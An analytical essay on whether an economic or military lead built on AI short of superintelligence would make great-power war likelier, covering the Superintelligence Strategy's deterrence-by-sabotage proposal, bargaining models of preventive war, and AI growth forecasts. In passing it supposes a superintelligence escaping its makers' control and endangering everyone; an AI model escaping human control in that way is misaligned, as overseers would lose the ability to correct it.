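# Would AI-Driven Economic and Military Dominance Be Destabilizing Without Superintelligence?

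## What the Superintelligence Strategy permits and what it treats as dangerous

Artificial intelligence can add to a state's power by enlarging the economy that pays for its armed forces and by making those forces fight better. Much of the debate about AI and great-power war concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. But much less capable AI (call it sub-superintelligent AI) could still leave one country far richer and better armed than the rest if it could do most or all of the work people now do, or if it greatly strengthened an army or a navy. Economists, military analysts and theorists of war have each studied parts of the question of whether such a lead would make war more likely.

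The question took on practical importance in March 2025, when Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They propose that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage, while continuing to compete to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI. Encouraging that competition while discouraging a race to superintelligence is sensible only if the competition is much safer, or if nobody could stop it anyway.

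### Deterrence, nonproliferation, competitiveness

The strategy has three parts, modeled on Cold War policy. On a podcast reported by The Washington Times (2025), Hendrycks recalled that the West had deterred the Soviet Union, kept fissile material from rogue actors and practiced containment. With China, he said, containment "largely looks like strategic competition".

The deterrence part rests on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. The argument is that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could threaten the survival of every other state, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody, itself included. Either way, rivals have reason to stop the project, and they probably have the means. Hendrycks and Khoja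 (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier data centers are too large and too hot to bury easily, that most laboratories guard their secrets poorly, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. Sabotage could begin with covert interference in a training run and escalate to physical strikes on data centers. A state that expects sabotage should therefore hold back.

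The parallel with MAD is loose, as Hendrycks and Khoja admit. MAD works through retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM works through disruption before the feared system exists, and they liken it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. (Critics, including Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, have questioned whether the threat would work, and Hendrycks and Khoja have replied to several of them.)

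The clearest trigger for sabotage is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Researchers call a recursion that makes progress very fast an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish recursion from today's AI-assisted research and consider it the most plausible way for one country to leave the others behind. They write that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a bid for superintelligence to the pursuit of a nuclear first strike that would disarm the enemy, and to defenses against ballistic missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such defenses by treaty in 1972, partly because a state that felt protected might feel free to attack. Ordinary commercial AI is not a target, and Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections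 partly so that nobody strikes a data center that only serves consumers.

Nonproliferation is aimed at terrorists and rogue states. It covers tracking high-end AI chips, protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and building safeguards into AI services to keep them from helping someone engineer a pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues do not direct these controls at the chip supplies of powerful states, so this part of the strategy would not stop a superpower from accumulating as much computing power as it could afford.

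In its chapter on competitiveness, Superintelligence Strategy turns from restraint to building military and economic strength. It urges states to secure supplies of drones, bring AI carefully into command and control (the means by which commanders receive information and issue orders), and use AI in offensive cyber operations. It also recommends producing advanced chips domestically, because so much of the present supply depends on Taiwan and a conflict there could cut it off. Its other recommendations are legal rules for AI agents and measures to keep a country politically stable while automation displaces workers and growth becomes explosive. Economists commonly use "explosive" for growth of about 30 percent a year or more, which doubles an economy in under three years, compared with more than twenty years at 3 percent.

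### How far the text calls this rivalry safe

Superintelligence Strategy offers a few phrases, but no sustained argument, to support the idea that economic and military competition with AI is stable. Its nonproliferation chapter describes rivals who "channel their competition into other arenas", and its conclusion says that competition "channels great-power rivalry" and that the proposed measures "stabilize progress". But redirecting a rivalry does not necessarily make it less violent. To show that it would, the paper would need some account of how large a lead in industry or weapons a rival would tolerate, and for how long.

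The closest thing to such support came six months later, when Hendrycks and Khoja contrasted sole access to superintelligence, which would let a state "completely dominate its rivals", with "many traditional military capability asymmetries", which they called "costly but bearable". The argument is short but has some force, because states have lived for long periods with rivals who had better tanks or more ships. But the claim covers only "many" asymmetries, and only traditional ones. An army supplied by factories that run almost without workers would hardly be traditional, and the contrast doesn't settle whether other states would find it bearable.

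Some readers have gone further than the text. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND, an American policy research institute, introduce the strategy as a vision of how the United States and China "could compete securely and safely" while their AI improves, and then evaluate its proposals. This reading is natural, because threatening sabotage against one activity while giving advice on how to succeed at another suggests that the second is tolerable. But the strategy may give this advice because states will compete with AI whatever anyone recommends, and a country that abstained would fall behind. In that case, the competitiveness chapter advises governments on how to compete well but leaves open whether the competition is dangerous.

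Hendrycks and colleagues warn of one danger, a "flash war", in which automated systems on two sides react to each other and escalate a small incident before any person can intervene. They include the word "carefully" in their advice on command and control for this reason.

### A line that is hard to hold

Several other passages are hard to reconcile with the idea that only superintelligence threatens peace. Superintelligence Strategy lists "destabilizing bids for economic and military dominance" among the threats that call for a response, wording that doesn't require superintelligence. It also defines MAIM broadly, as rivals sabotaging any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", though the activity it singles out in practice is recursion, which is much narrower. If recursion alone triggers sabotage, a country may automate its whole economy without interference. But if any bid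 for dominance does, a sufficiently ambitious program of robot factories might also be a target, and countries would be allowed to compete only if they didn't win by much.

Hendrycks and colleagues call AI chips the currency of economic power. Historically, a country's output depended heavily on the number and skill of its workers. Once AI agents can do the same work, a government or company can buy labor by buying chips, and the workforce can grow as fast as the chip supply rather than the population. Zvi draws the same conclusion in his review of the paper, *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. When AI can do most labor, he argues, the amount of inference (running trained models, as opposed to training them) a country can afford becomes a prime determinant of its economic power "even if there is no full strategic dominance". A government that follows the advice to expand domestic chip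 production therefore adds to its labor force as well as protecting its supply chain, and a rival can gauge the increase by counting the chips.

If two economies start out equal and one grows at 30 percent a year while the other grows at 3 percent, the first will be about ten times the size of the second after ten years. Nobody knows whether 30 percent growth is possible or whether one country could keep others from matching it. If both were possible, the gap would arise through the competition that the strategy encourages.

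Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military superiority. Subnuclear dominance would let a state subdue its rivals while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. It might come from greatly improved drones or a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure. A strategic monopoly would also overturn the nuclear balance, for instance through missile defenses good enough to stop a retaliatory strike, and would leave other states at the holder's mercy. Because a victim of subnuclear dominance could still destroy its attacker, the distinction supports the view that this lesser superiority is survivable. But it does not show that a nuclear-armed state would tolerate a rival acquiring the ability to defeat it in every war short of a nuclear one. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, and they also discuss the fear that drives states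 to preventive action.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to win the AI race outright, and *Superintelligence Strategy* cites him as an advocate of strategic monopoly. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he insists that "no godlike advances are necessary for a decisive military advantage". He imagines economic growth in the tens of percent a year, multiplying robot factories, millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. His scenario also includes billions of superintelligent scientists, so it is poor evidence for what lesser systems could do. But producing weapons in those quantities depends more on automated manufacturing than on exceptional intelligence.

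Superintelligence Strategy gives three reasons for treating superintelligence as special. It might arrive suddenly, through a recursion in which AI develops better AI. It might cancel nuclear deterrence. And its makers might lose control of it, which would endanger even their allies. The risk of losing control does set superintelligence apart, since a factory robot or a targeting program is much less likely to escape human control and threaten everyone. The other two seem more like differences of degree. Hendrycks and Khoja write that the ability to field breakthroughs faster than anyone else matters more than any particular superweapon, and a country with a large lead in AI short of superintelligence would have some of that ability too.

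The boundary also poses a practical problem, because AI that can do all human work can, almost by definition, do AI research. A country with such systems could start a recursion just by moving some of its automated workforce from designing engines to designing AI models, perhaps on the same chips. The change might be hard to see from abroad. A rival that was losing the permitted competition would have to worry about both the lead itself and what the leader might do with it next.

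### Three meanings of instability

OpenAI has written that AI is already becoming capable enough to begin disrupting the foundations of international stability. Claims like this can mean quite different things, and an argument that succeeds for one meaning may fail for another.

It may refer to pressure for preventive war, meaning war begun to stop a rival from growing stronger. A state that thinks it has an even chance of winning a war this year, but only one chance in five a decade from now, has a reason to fight early even if its rival has threatened nothing. The rival could promise restraint once it is strong, but it cannot bind itself to keep that promise (theorists call this the commitment problem). Hendrycks and Khoja foresee this pressure in the race for superintelligence, where a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting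 its rivals' projects or stealing their models. The same reasoning would apply to a country losing the ordinary economic and military competition, if the loss looked severe enough and hard enough to reverse.

Pressure to strike first in a crisis arises when each side's forces are both deadly and vulnerable, so that whoever shoots first does much better. This can happen even if the two sides are exactly equal and neither is growing. A war that results from this pressure is preemptive, meaning that a government attacks because it believes it is about to be attacked. Missile defense can add to the pressure, because a shield that could not stop a full attack might still stop the weaker retaliation of an enemy that has already been hit. Automated weapons that leave commanders minutes instead of days to decide would also make the pressure worse, as would fear of a flash war.

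Finally, arms racing means that each side builds because the other does. It can waste enormous sums without making war more likely. It is destabilizing in the sense relevant to great-power war only when it gives a state a reason to strike early, gamble in a crisis, or coerce others because it believes they will have to give way.

These distinctions also explain why a changed balance of power need not be an unstable one. In the earlier example, the state whose chance of victory falls from one in two to one in five is tempted to fight during the decline, before it is too late. Once the odds have settled at one in five, it loses nothing more by waiting. It may have to make concessions, and it may suffer bullying, which could lead to war if the stronger side demands too much. But a lopsided balance that is visible to everyone and no longer changing gives less cause for preventive war than a nearly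 even one that is shifting fast. If the weaker state also has nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike, there is a limit to what the stronger can safely demand. This is probably the best case for the strategy's tolerance of ordinary competition, and it depends on how quickly the lead opens and whether the nuclear forces stay secure.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. This expectation could be dangerous even if it were false, because a state might start a war to prevent a rival's dominance that would never have come.

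In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned with RAND, specialists debate whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. The strategy's division between forbidden and permitted competition similarly depends on whether economic or military dominance built on sub-superintelligent AI would itself make great-power war more likely, and whether it would be as dangerous as a bid for superintelligence.

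## Theory: when a shift in power leads to war

Whether a lead built on sub-superintelligent AI could cause a war depends partly on why states fight at all. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) begins with the puzzle of why states fight when war destroys things both sides value, and both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever outcome the war would produce. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each would lose 0.2 from the fighting whether or not it wins. War is then worth 0.3 to each on average, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 0.3. Saying that a state went to war because it expected to gain therefore doesn't explain much, since a deal could have given it more.

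Fearon found two explanations that survive even if leaders reason clearly and care about the costs to their country. One is private information. A state knows its own strength and determination better than its rival does, and it has reason to exaggerate both, so talking may not reveal what terms the other side would really accept. The other is the commitment problem, where both sides know which deal they would prefer to war but one of them would have reason to break it later. (Fearon also considered disputes over things that nobody can divide. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that these are commitment problems too, because the two sides could draw lots for the thing if each trusted the other to accept the result.)

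A rising state's promises face a commitment problem because, once it is strong, it can demand more, and its rival will have to concede rather than fight at worse odds. In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later. It need not expect an invasion or think the rising state is unusually greedy.

### Deriving the condition

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period. The declining state would win a war with probability p now and p′ next period, and the probability stays at p′ after that. The winner keeps the prize permanently. War lowers the declining state's payoff by c per period, and the discount factor d is the weight that state gives to a benefit next period compared with the same benefit now.

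If the declining state fights now, it expects p − c in every period. If it waits, the most that the riser can give it this period is the whole prize, worth 1. From the next period on, the riser will offer just enough to stop it from fighting, which is p′ − c, or nothing at all if p′ − c is negative. A benefit that arrives every period, starting today, is worth its amount divided by (1 − d). So the declining state fights if

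(p − c) / (1 − d) > 1 + d × max(0, p′ − c) / (1 − d)

and multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives

p − c > (1 − d) + d × max(0, p′ − c).

Fearon wrote the condition in terms of the riser's odds and treated the cost of war as a single sum rather than a charge in each period, but the algebra is otherwise the same. With d = 0.9 it gives these results:

| Case | p | p′ | c | Fighting now | Waiting (at best) | Result |
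|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fall of 20 points | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 | War |
| First of four falls of 5 points | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.325 | Peace |
| Last of four falls of 5 points | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.19 | Peace |
| Total collapse, very costly war | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Peace |

The first three cases have different results because the riser can hand over no more than the whole prize in any one period. The size of the decline cannot explain the difference, since the declining state ends up with a 30 percent chance of winning in all three. When the odds fall by 5 points at a time, the riser can keep the peace by handing over 75 percent of the prize in the first period, then 70, 65 and 60 percent, and 10 percent once the shift is complete. When the whole fall comes at once, it would have to hand over 210 percent in the first period. At the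 starting odds, the riser can offset a fall of just under eight points at most in one period.

In the last row, war is so destructive that it might represent a nuclear war. Fighting is worth only 0.05 to the declining state even before its decline, which is less than the state would get by taking what it can for one period and then losing everything. So no shift in power leads to war, however large or fast it is.

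These numbers are illustrations, and the results are sensitive to d. If the declining state weights next period's benefits at 97 percent of today's, the riser can compensate for a fall of only about two points per period, and the four small steps would also end in war. Even the very costly war becomes worth fighting for some shifts. The nuclear result holds for every discount factor only if c is at least as large as p, meaning the expected losses from fighting match or exceed the expected winnings. Two comparisons are more robust than the thresholds. A faster fall is harder to compensate for, and a costlier war makes a state tolerate more.

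The condition applies whatever causes the shift. A fall of 20 points has the same effect whether it comes from a superintelligence, a million cheap drones or an economy that has doubled in three years. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's two mechanisms to argue that the approach of superintelligence carries a significant risk of preemptive war. The same reasoning covers lesser systems if they move the odds as far and as fast. Superintelligence might well produce a larger and more sudden shift, which would make it more dangerous, but an industrial or military lead that grew fast enough could also cross the threshold.

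The condition also implies that a strong state facing decline is more likely to attack than a weak one. With the numbers used above (d = 0.9, c = 0.2), a state whose chance of winning is about to fall from 80 to 60 percent would attack, since fighting is worth 0.6 and waiting only 0.46. A state whose chance is about to fall from 30 to 10 percent would not, because it has too little to gain from war even before the decline. So an already weak rival has little reason for preventive war when the leader pulls further ahead, but a strong state has much more reason when a challenger suddenly overtakes it.

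Powell generalized the argument by showing that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting. In his version of the preventive-war model, the declining state makes the offers and so keeps that surplus, whereas in Fearon's the rising state makes the demands and takes it. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize and both states are very patient, war occurs in Powell's version only when the shift exceeds 25 points, so a 20-point fall would not cause one. War is less likely when the rising state must leave its rival a decent share, perhaps because it needs the rival's markets or minerals, than when it can take as much as the rival will concede.

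### Can the rival see it coming?

In the model, both states know exactly how the odds will change, but governments will not know this about AI. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large, rapid shifts in power result from a state's decision to invest in its military, not from differences in economic growth between countries. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, it can threaten a preventive war, and the rising state, knowing this, will not invest, so peace prevails. If the rival cannot see the investment, the rising state may be tempted to build in secret and present the new balance as an accomplished fact. Knowing this, the rival may strike without conclusive evidence that the rising state is arming.

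Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a blog post by one of their Yale colleagues, highlights the claim that dangerous shifts in power almost always result from deliberate choices. If true, this is reassuring, because slow differences in growth would rarely be dangerous and governments could deter the fast changes. But AI may weaken the distinction between economic growth and a choice to build military power, because a country that automates its factories gets richer and invests in military potential at the same time. Giving up an automated economy might deprive a government of most of its future income, a far greater loss than giving up a secret weapons program, so a threat of war would have to be far more severe and believable to stop it from automating. Growth of 30 percent a year would also blur the contrast between slow economic change and fast rearmament.

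Rivals can see large data centers but may not be able to tell what they are for. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, contributors to the Perry World House collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military applications are deeply integrated and often work identically, so checking the difference would mean prying into a state's economic and military secrets. Miles Brundage, another contributor, also doubts that outward signs alone would show what a country's computing power is for. Rivals would then see that a shift in power might be under way without knowing how much of it would be military. Debs and Monteiro expect attacks on suspicion under conditions close to these.

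This helps to sort out a disagreement in the collection about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger comes mostly from a long ambiguous period before AGI, in which states misjudge one another, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous, partly because competitors cut corners on safety. Kreps is describing Fearon's information problem, which openness would reduce, but openness wouldn't solve the commitment problem. Two governments that agreed completely about a coming 20-point fall would have, if anything, a clearer reason to fight, and a faster shift would leave less time for compensation.

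Karl Mueller, in the same collection, considers preventive attack the most relevant path from an AGI race to war and argues that leaders' beliefs and expectations matter more than the actual rate of progress. The model's p′ is also an expectation. Mueller assumes that AGI will not arrive before the 2030s and will then take more than a few years to spread through major economies and armed forces. Such gradual adoption would make an AI-driven shift more like the four small steps, provided that rivals expected it to be gradual.

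A preventive attack can also fall short of full-scale war. Mueller includes sabotage, cyberattacks and assassination among the possible methods, some of which require very little investment. In the model, sabotage that only slowed the shift could even keep the peace by turning one large fall in power into several smaller ones. But the victim might retaliate, and the two sides could end up in a larger war that neither would have started deliberately.

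### Sharing the gains, and other guarantees

In the model, the rising state can offer concessions in each period, but it cannot give away the source of its strength. Fearon noted that a real state might do so, since a rising state that expects an attack has reason to transfer some of its new power to its rival. He interpreted the old European practice of territorial compensation in this way. When one state gained land, it was expected to let others gain too, which reduced their incentive to attack it.

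A leader in AI could sell chips to a rival, publish model weights or help the rival build its own data centers. Each of these transfers would raise the rival's p′, so it would be a stronger guarantee than a written promise of good behavior. The value of the guarantee depends on whether the leader can take back the transfer. Brundage suggests that exported chips might carry remote off-switches, which would deactivate them if a buyer broke agreed safety rules. The switches may help enforce those rules, but a rival would gain little security from an industrial AI workforce running on chips that its competitor could turn off in a crisis.

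Signals of intent might also help. *Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, models a declining state that is unsure whether a rising state's interests conflict with its own. The declining state can adopt limited containment short of war, which gives a hostile rising state less reason to feign cooperation. Cooperation then becomes better evidence of good intentions, and this evidence can dissuade the declining state from war even when the shift in power is large. In this model, preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows that the two sides' goals are incompatible. Export controls might serve as this kind of containment, but they could equally persuade their target that its own prospects are getting worse.

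This is probably the most hopeful objection to the simple model, but it applies better to some disputes than others. The United States and China already know that they disagree about Taiwan, so neither government would learn much about that dispute from friendly signals on other issues. Fearon's commitment problem also doesn't depend on uncertainty about intentions, because a rising state whose aims were well understood would still exploit its advantage.

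### What a war would settle

The assumption that the winner keeps the prize permanently makes preventive war look more attractive than it probably is. If the war's result lasts only five periods, after which the declining state gets the 10 percent it would have had to accept without fighting, and the other numbers stay as in the first row of the table, fighting is worth about 0.06 and waiting 0.19. Fighting becomes the better choice only if the result lasts at least 13 periods.

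Bombs can destroy a rival's data centers and chip factories, which take years to rebuild, but knowledge of how to train models would survive in many places. A successful attack would therefore delay the threat from a rival's AI more often than it would end it. A government might still consider a delay of a few years worth a war if it expected to overtake its rival in that time.

In his essay for the Perry World House collection, Fearon argues that even massive AI-driven growth would give a country no meaningful military advantage over a nuclear-armed adversary, meaning the ability to take its territory. North Korea's economy is tiny next to those of its adversaries, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, great-power conflicts resembled wrestling matches, which the bigger and more skillful side could win even if it cared less. Now they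 are closer to auctions, in which states bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the balance of interests matters at least as much as the balance of conventional power.

In terms of the condition, nuclear weapons raise c and keep p from changing much, since a state with a secure arsenal cannot lose its capital to a state with a larger economy. Fearon intends his argument to cover everything from present AI to superintelligence. He concludes that the fear of a rival getting AGI first doesn't justify intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks. If he is right, the permitted competition is much less dangerous than the pre-nuclear version of his model would suggest. His argument depends on whether AI would leave nuclear forces secure, which is a technical question.

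One exception in the essay deserves more weight than it gets there. Fearon allows that states which exploit AI first on the battlefield might take non-vital territory, even from nuclear-armed opponents, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Leaders who thought they could keep such a war conventional would expect a cost closer to 0.2 than 0.45. The relevant odds would be those of winning around Taiwan, which could change quickly. So the theory gives little reason to expect a preventive war to conquer a nuclear power. It gives more reason to worry that nuclear powers will fight a limited war, which could escalate, over something the weaker side expects to lose later.

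### Other routes from an AI lead to war

A stable balance of power can also break down if striking first gives an advantage. Fearon showed that no peaceful division can hold if attacking first, rather than being attacked, raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. If war costs each side 20% of the value of what is in dispute, attacking first would have to raise that chance by more than 40 percentage points. Powell treats this as another power shift, since a state that keeps negotiating gives the other side the chance to strike first. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own, and thought they mostly narrow the range of acceptable deals and make other bargaining problems harder to solve. AI weapons that favored surprise attacks could do both.

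States sometimes dispute things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights. Each concession makes the other side stronger and better able to demand another. Fearon found that states can still avoid war by bargaining if they can make the concessions small enough. War becomes possible when a single concession sharply changes the odds of winning a war. A world center of advanced chip production might be such an object, since its owner could control much of the supply of automated labor and it may be impossible to hand over in small parts.

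Powell describes another path to war that requires no shift in power. If defense takes a large share of a country's resources year after year, the country may prefer to fight once and then spend the money on something else. Most models of war leave this out because they treat arms as free. If the attacker has no advantage and both states are very patient, at least one side prefers war when fighting would destroy a smaller share of their combined resources than they spend on deterring each other. For example, if war would destroy 20 percent of those resources, at least one side would prefer war if deterrence took 25 percent, but neither would if it took 5 percent. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. An AI arms race would have this effect only if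 military spending grew faster than the economies that paid for it. Rapid growth could make the same arsenal easier to afford, at least for the country that was growing.

Powell also drops the assumption that a state acts as one person. Leaders who expect to lose office if peace continues may prefer a war that improves their chances of keeping it, even if a settlement would be better for their country. Automation could put leaders in this position if it ruined the industries or workers they depended on for support.

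### Theories that look elsewhere for the danger

In power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski set out in *World Politics* (1958), international politics is a hierarchy led by one dominant state, which has largely shaped the existing order and benefits from it. War becomes likely when a powerful and dissatisfied challenger draws level, because only then can it hope to change the order by force. A large gap in power preserves peace because weaker states cannot win a war and the dominant state does not need one.

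In Organski's theory, unlike the bargaining account, the attacker is the rising state, frustrated with its place, rather than the declining one, and the danger comes from rough equality rather than fast change. The theory's prediction about an AI lead therefore depends on which state gets it. If the United States started ahead and pulled away from China, the two would become less equal and war less likely. If China overtook the United States, they would have to pass through rough equality, even if only briefly. The theory offers some support for letting an established leader extend its advantage, but none for the idea that competition is safe whoever wins.

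William Wohlforth reached a similar view of large leads for different reasons. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), he argued that the American advantage after the Cold War was peaceful as well as durable. America led in economic, military and technological power at once, so no other great power could expect to win a struggle for primacy, and nobody was likely to miscalculate the outcome. Other states had little hope of restoring a balance, because an alliance is less effective than a single country of the same total strength, and countries across the oceans had more to fear from one another than from America. On this reasoning, a country that led in AI by a wide margin and in every respect would make great-power war less likely.

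Wohlforth, however, was describing a lead that already existed, and the United States gained that lead when its main rival collapsed. An AI leader would have to build its lead while a functioning, nuclear-armed rival watched. The bargaining model and the unipolar theory can both be right, since the first concerns the transition and the second the years after it. Wohlforth's case also rested partly on geography, because a distant power seems less threatening than one next door. Distance would reassure other states less if AI gave the leader cheap long-range weapons or the ability to disrupt their infrastructure from home.

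Dale Copeland's theory of trade expectations, presented in *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996), puts less weight on the gap in power than on whether states expect trade to continue. A state that depends on foreign trade and expects it to continue has a reason to keep the peace, because war would destroy something valuable. If it expects others to cut off that trade, its dependence becomes a reason to fight while it still can. A country falling behind in AI might accept its position if it could keep buying chips and AI services and selling its own goods in return. It would have much more reason for war if the leader restricted exports, or if the leader's automated factories made everything so cheaply that the leader no longer needed imports.

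Copeland's account helps explain why some rising states go to war. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that the models of Fearon and Powell predict that rising states will keep the peace, since they gain strength by waiting, yet Germany and Japan went to war in the 1930s and 1940s while they were weak and rising. Such states must have expected their position to get worse, possibly because they feared losing access to supplies. A country whose growth depended on chips that its rivals could withhold would have an obvious reason for the same fear.

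All of these theories imply that a wide, established lead is fairly safe, although Copeland warns about a leader that shuts others out. They differ mainly about how a lead opens. On that question, the bargaining model seems the best guide because it explains why the two sides cannot simply make a deal. Power transition theory does not similarly explain why a challenger at parity would have to fight for concessions it could negotiate.

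### RAND's models of the race

Two RAND studies apply game theory to the race for AGI. They bear on whether states would hold back from seeking an economic or military lead, but they don't test whether such a lead causes war. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries racing for AGI that need not be superintelligent. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit A, the other receives a smaller benefit B as the technology spreads, and both suffer a shared harm if either has accelerated.

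Suppose that A is 10 and B is 4, and that a country keeping to the baseline against an accelerating rival has a 30 percent chance of being first instead of 50 percent. Accelerating alone then raises a country's expected benefit by 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. If the shared cost is below 1.2, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If the cost is above 1.2, mutual restraint can hold, provided each trusts the other to keep to it. The gap between winner and loser drives the race, so anything that helps the follower catch up, such as trade or the sale of AI services, weakens the reason to accelerate.

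In a version of the game more relevant to lesser AI, the countries play repeatedly until AGI arrives and earn returns from incremental progress in the meantime. Suppose AGI has a 90 percent chance of not arriving in a given round and neither country changes its pace in response to the other. If accelerating alone brings higher interim returns than mutual restraint, restraint holds only when the shared cost exceeds the first-mover incentive by more than nine times the difference between those returns. The further off AGI is, the more the decision depends on interim returns. Abraham and colleagues also show that countries can sustain restraint by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other does, so long as AGI is distant enough and both earn more in the meantime by going slowly together than by racing together. But AI that makes money and strengthens armies every year would tend to reward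 speed well before anybody reached AGI, so advice to compete hard in lesser AI while holding back from the frontier could be difficult to follow.

Neither country can attack in the game. Great-power instability is only part of the shared cost, which both countries know and which is the same for each, so the model cannot show when a losing country would turn to force. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) comes closer to showing this. Its first model is a one-shot game between the United States and China without superweapons. Mutual cooperation yields the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and possible preemptive strikes, and each makes the competition more unstable. Cooperation becomes attractive when he includes cumulative dangers that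 threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

If Root's starting model is a fair picture of the incentives, rivals would have reason to sabotage each other over growth even before anyone tried to build superintelligence. The shared dangers that might restrain them are also greatest for the most advanced systems. An automated shipyard is a threat mainly to its owner's rivals, so the owner has no comparable reason to stop building.

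## Growth models: how far and how fast one economy could pull ahead

In the theory of preventive war, much depends on how fast a state's odds of winning a war would fall. Growth economics can't be used to estimate that, but it offers some evidence on how fast the two sides' economies might diverge. Almost all of this work assumes peace, so the follower may imitate, invest or restrict trade but never attacks.

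### How AI labor could speed growth

Adding machines ordinarily brings diminishing returns because the number of workers barely changes. If a haulage firm buys every driver a second truck, deliveries hardly increase. AI that can do the driver's job removes this limit, since a country can then add drivers the same way it adds trucks.

*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses a simple model in which machines do a fraction f of the economy's tasks and people do the rest. Doubling the stock of machines multiplies output by 2 to the power f, so output rises 23 percent at f = 0.3, 87 percent at f = 0.9, and 100 percent at f = 1. Once machines do every task, the economy can grow as fast as it can turn its output into more machines. The essay puts that rate at about 18 percent a year, based on work by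 the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and offers 15 years as a guess for how long leading economies would take to automate that far. It assumes robots that can do most physical work almost as well as people, but nothing smarter than the people they replace.

Growth could be faster still if AI also did research. Better technology raises output, part of that output pays for more AI researchers, and they improve the technology again. With both loops running, the growth rate can rise from year to year, which is how growth reaches 30 percent or more in some models. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares growth scenarios, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that growth could reach 30 percent by the end of the decade.

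### Weak links

Many economists expect far less. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that, within individual tasks in the United States, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. A task's productivity therefore grows faster once machines take it over. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a conversation with the two economists, attributes around half of past growth to automation. But most production needs many tasks that cannot substitute for one another, so the slow ones (the weak links) would limit growth even if AI took over many more tasks.

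Suppose making a product takes ten hours of work, one for each of ten tasks. If AI does five of the tasks instantly, output per worker doubles. If it does nine, output per worker rises tenfold but no further, because the tenth task still takes an hour. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will not accelerate until automation has removed the vast majority of these "weak links", the tasks that hold back output as the tenth does here.

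The resulting forecasts are modest. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites forecasts from Jones and Tonetti's paper that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. The economist Daron Acemoglu is more pessimistic. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites his estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, and probably less, because tasks that depend on context and have no clear measure of success are hard to automate.

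Economists differ about which link would be the weakest. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes verification, because even if AI did 99 percent of the work, the remaining 1 percent, in which people check it, would still set the pace. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) proposes physical work. If computing power has a ceiling, people could keep physical jobs that would take a very large amount of it to automate. If computing power grows without limit, people keep a role only if no finite amount could automate at least one essential physical task. Adoption also takes time. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites the "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend heavily on reorganizing around a new technology before any gain appears in the statistics.

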